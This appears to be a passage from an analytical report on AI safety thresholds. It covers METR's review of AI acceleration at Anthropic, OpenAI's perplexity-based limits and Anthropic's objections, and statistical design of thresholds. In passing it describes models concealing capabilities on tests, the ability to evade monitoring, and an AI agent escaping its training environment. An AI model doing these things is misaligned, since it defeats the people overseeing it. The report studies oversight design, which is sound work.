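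A company could be above or below a threshold near 2 depending on whether the threshold counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to messier work.

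Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

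On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company could therefore acknowledge meeting the threshold without withdrawing its August claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

It makes sense to let expected progress trigger a threshold, because measuring a rate of progress takes months of data and the next few models might arrive before the measurement is finished. But nobody outside a company can check what it expects, so a company that didn't want to cross the threshold could lower its forecast.

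### Pacing AI by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed thresholds that would apply to every leading developer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

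A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If a text has *N* tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Lower is better for both log-perplexity and perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Developers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because they try to reduce it during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

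*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published, measured on text from its codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that scored below 0.8 began to show transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and a model at about 0.76 was solving open mathematical problems that researchers had worked on for years.

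These small differences compound across tokens. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token (the geometric mean) rose from 40% at 0.91 to 47% at 0.76. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that makes the exact text about 3.3 million times (e¹⁵) as probable under the better model.

The distance from the best possible score may matter more than the score itself. No model can predict text perfectly, so log-perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed more than a third of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a tenth if the floor is 0.20. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledged that very small falls near the floor could bring enormous jumps in intelligence.

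On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, developed this into a proposal for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Their two principles, as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, are that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They didn't give a number for it or say who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't.

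Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, partly because it doesn't cover the second stage of training. In that stage, reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

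His figures show how much this leaves out. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them alongside scores on AECI, the capability index that METR used:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
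| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same perplexity but differ by 15.5 points in capability. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Each company measures loss on its own code, so we can compare the slopes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves but not their values.

凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes two more objections from Kaplan. A company could easily avoid the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker. A limit on pretraining would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, complying with the limit could make AI more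 dangerous.

Besides loss, he would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating research. These are closer to the danger but harder to measure. METR, for example, could only guess how much of Anthropic's speed-up was due to AI.

Governments have run into a similar problem with rules that depend on the scale of training. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several countries assumed larger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. Epoch AI has pointed out that the same amount of computing power can produce very different levels of ability depending on the kind of training.

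Perplexity could still be useful alongside other measures. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noticed that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly. He concluded that most of the company's progress between those two models came from later stages of training. Capability tests alone could not have distinguished that progress from progress in pretraining.

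### Designing a threshold for readings near the line

Near a threshold, a little noise can change the decision. Suppose a rule like xAI's allows release if a model answers fewer than 5% of restricted queries, and the developer tests 400 of them. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% would pass almost half the time. One whose true rate is 6% would pass about 17% of the time, but if the developer could run the test three times and report only the best result, it would pass about 43% of the time without the developer lying about any result.

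A safety margin makes it much harder for a model with too high a true failure rate to pass by chance. If the rule allows at most 12 failing answers out of 400, or 3%, a model with a true rate of 5% passes only about 4% of the time. However, a model with a true rate of 3% would fail the test more than 40% of the time. A developer can reduce that risk by running a larger test. With 4,000 queries, the pass mark can rise to about 4.4% and still give similar protection against passing the 5% model. The rule should also state in advance how many times the developer may repeat the test, and require it to publish every result.

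A developer can also game a test by training a model on similar questions, so an outside organisation should keep some of the test questions secret. For thresholds on dangerous abilities, both the developer and the model may have a reason to make the score too low, and Stelling and colleagues mention that a model might conceal what it can do. A rule that responds to several indicators is harder to get around, but it produces more false alarms, as an audit with many scores does.

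A change in how an indicator is measured can also move a model across a threshold. OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI's perplexity figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model's log-perplexity on it is 0.90. If a new method splits the passage into 900 longer tokens, and the model predicts the passage as a whole equally well, its log-perplexity becomes 1.00. That change is bigger than the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A shared limit would therefore need to use loss per character, or some other unit that doesn't depend on how a company splits the text.

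Successive models may also score alternately above and below a threshold, so that a developer keeps adding and removing the same safeguards. A framework could avoid this by setting a lower threshold for removing safeguards than for adding them. For example, it could require stronger safeguards once a reading reaches 5%, and allow the developer to remove them only after two models in a row score below 3%. It makes sense for removal to be slower, since an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missing one.

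Safeguards take time to build, so a company also needs an early-warning level that it will reach well before the threshold itself. The distance between them should be at least:

expected rate of change × time needed to prepare

An early warning based on the past rate of progress can come too late if progress speeds up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose the company must have safeguards ready when log-perplexity reaches 0.70, and they take six months to prepare. At the old rate, a warning at 0.711 would leave enough time. At the new rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.711 to 0.70 in less than a month, so the company would need the warning at 0.778. The new rate is uncertain because it comes from only a few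 models and OpenAI used little test data, so the company should probably set the warning even earlier.

Another approach is to act when a company can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its framework required a set of protections, the ASL-3 Standard, for models that might help people make weapons capable of catastrophic harm. These protections included stronger security against the theft of model weights. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 required the standard but could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

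Under this rule, a company has to act unless it can rule the danger out, so poor tests lead to more safeguards and the company has a reason to run better ones. Under an ordinary threshold, a company that runs poor tests may never find proof that its model is dangerous, and so never has to act. Anthropic also said the rule allowed it to develop and refine the protections before it needed them.

The rule works well for safeguards that a company can apply unnecessarily without much harm. It would be much harder to follow if it required a pause in development. As models improve, companies will struggle to rule out a growing number of dangers, as Anthropic did with automated research, and pausing each time would soon stop development almost permanently. Some people would welcome that, but a company is more likely to change the rule.

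### Whether readings have changed decisions

Opus 4 is good evidence that test results can change what a company does. Anthropic said the model's test performance was why it couldn't rule out the need for stronger protections, and it then applied them. Other clear examples are hard to find. Anthropic also limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its capabilities, but that was a judgement about a very large improvement, not a response to a small change.

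Companies can also change the requirement when a model gets close to it. Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic revised its framework to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to cover. The company described this as a minor revision. The change made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it, though it may have been a sensible correction, since defending against one's own most skilled employees is extremely difficult. Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but its May 2025 framework did not publicly define it.

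Other companies have made similar changes. Stelling and colleagues found that several revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Because companies often don't publish a list of changes with their reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company learned something or just wanted more freedom. The AI Safety Index found that by the summer of 2026, four leading companies had also retreated from their pledges to pause. If a company will move a threshold when a model approaches it, small changes in the indicator near that threshold matter much less than the framework implies.

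Competition is probably a large part of the reason. A company that pauses alone loses customers and staff to those that don't, and may not make the world any safer. This is the best argument for shared limits such as OpenAI's, even if perplexity is the wrong measure for them.

Incidents seem to prompt companies to act more reliably than indicator readings do. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment. An incident is hard to explain away, and staff can see from it what they have to fix. But incidents are no substitute for thresholds, because the first one could come too late to prevent the worst outcomes.

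Outside reviews have had some effect, at least on what companies publish. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected the company to revise the public version as the two had discussed. Five days after METR criticized the August report, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but the statement appeared in a securities filing, and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose such things.

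There is less evidence that grades change how companies behave. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The strongest example in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose researchers got new disclosures from companies in 2024 by asking for them. But disclosing information is easier for a company than delaying a model. Companies that had pledged to pause also weakened those pledges while the AI Safety Index was grading them.

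Before each important test, companies could write down what they plan to do with the model, then record whether the result changed the plan. This would make it easier to tell whether readings affect decisions. A board or regulator that saw 20 tests in a row with no change would have reason to ask whether any possible result would have changed the company's plans.
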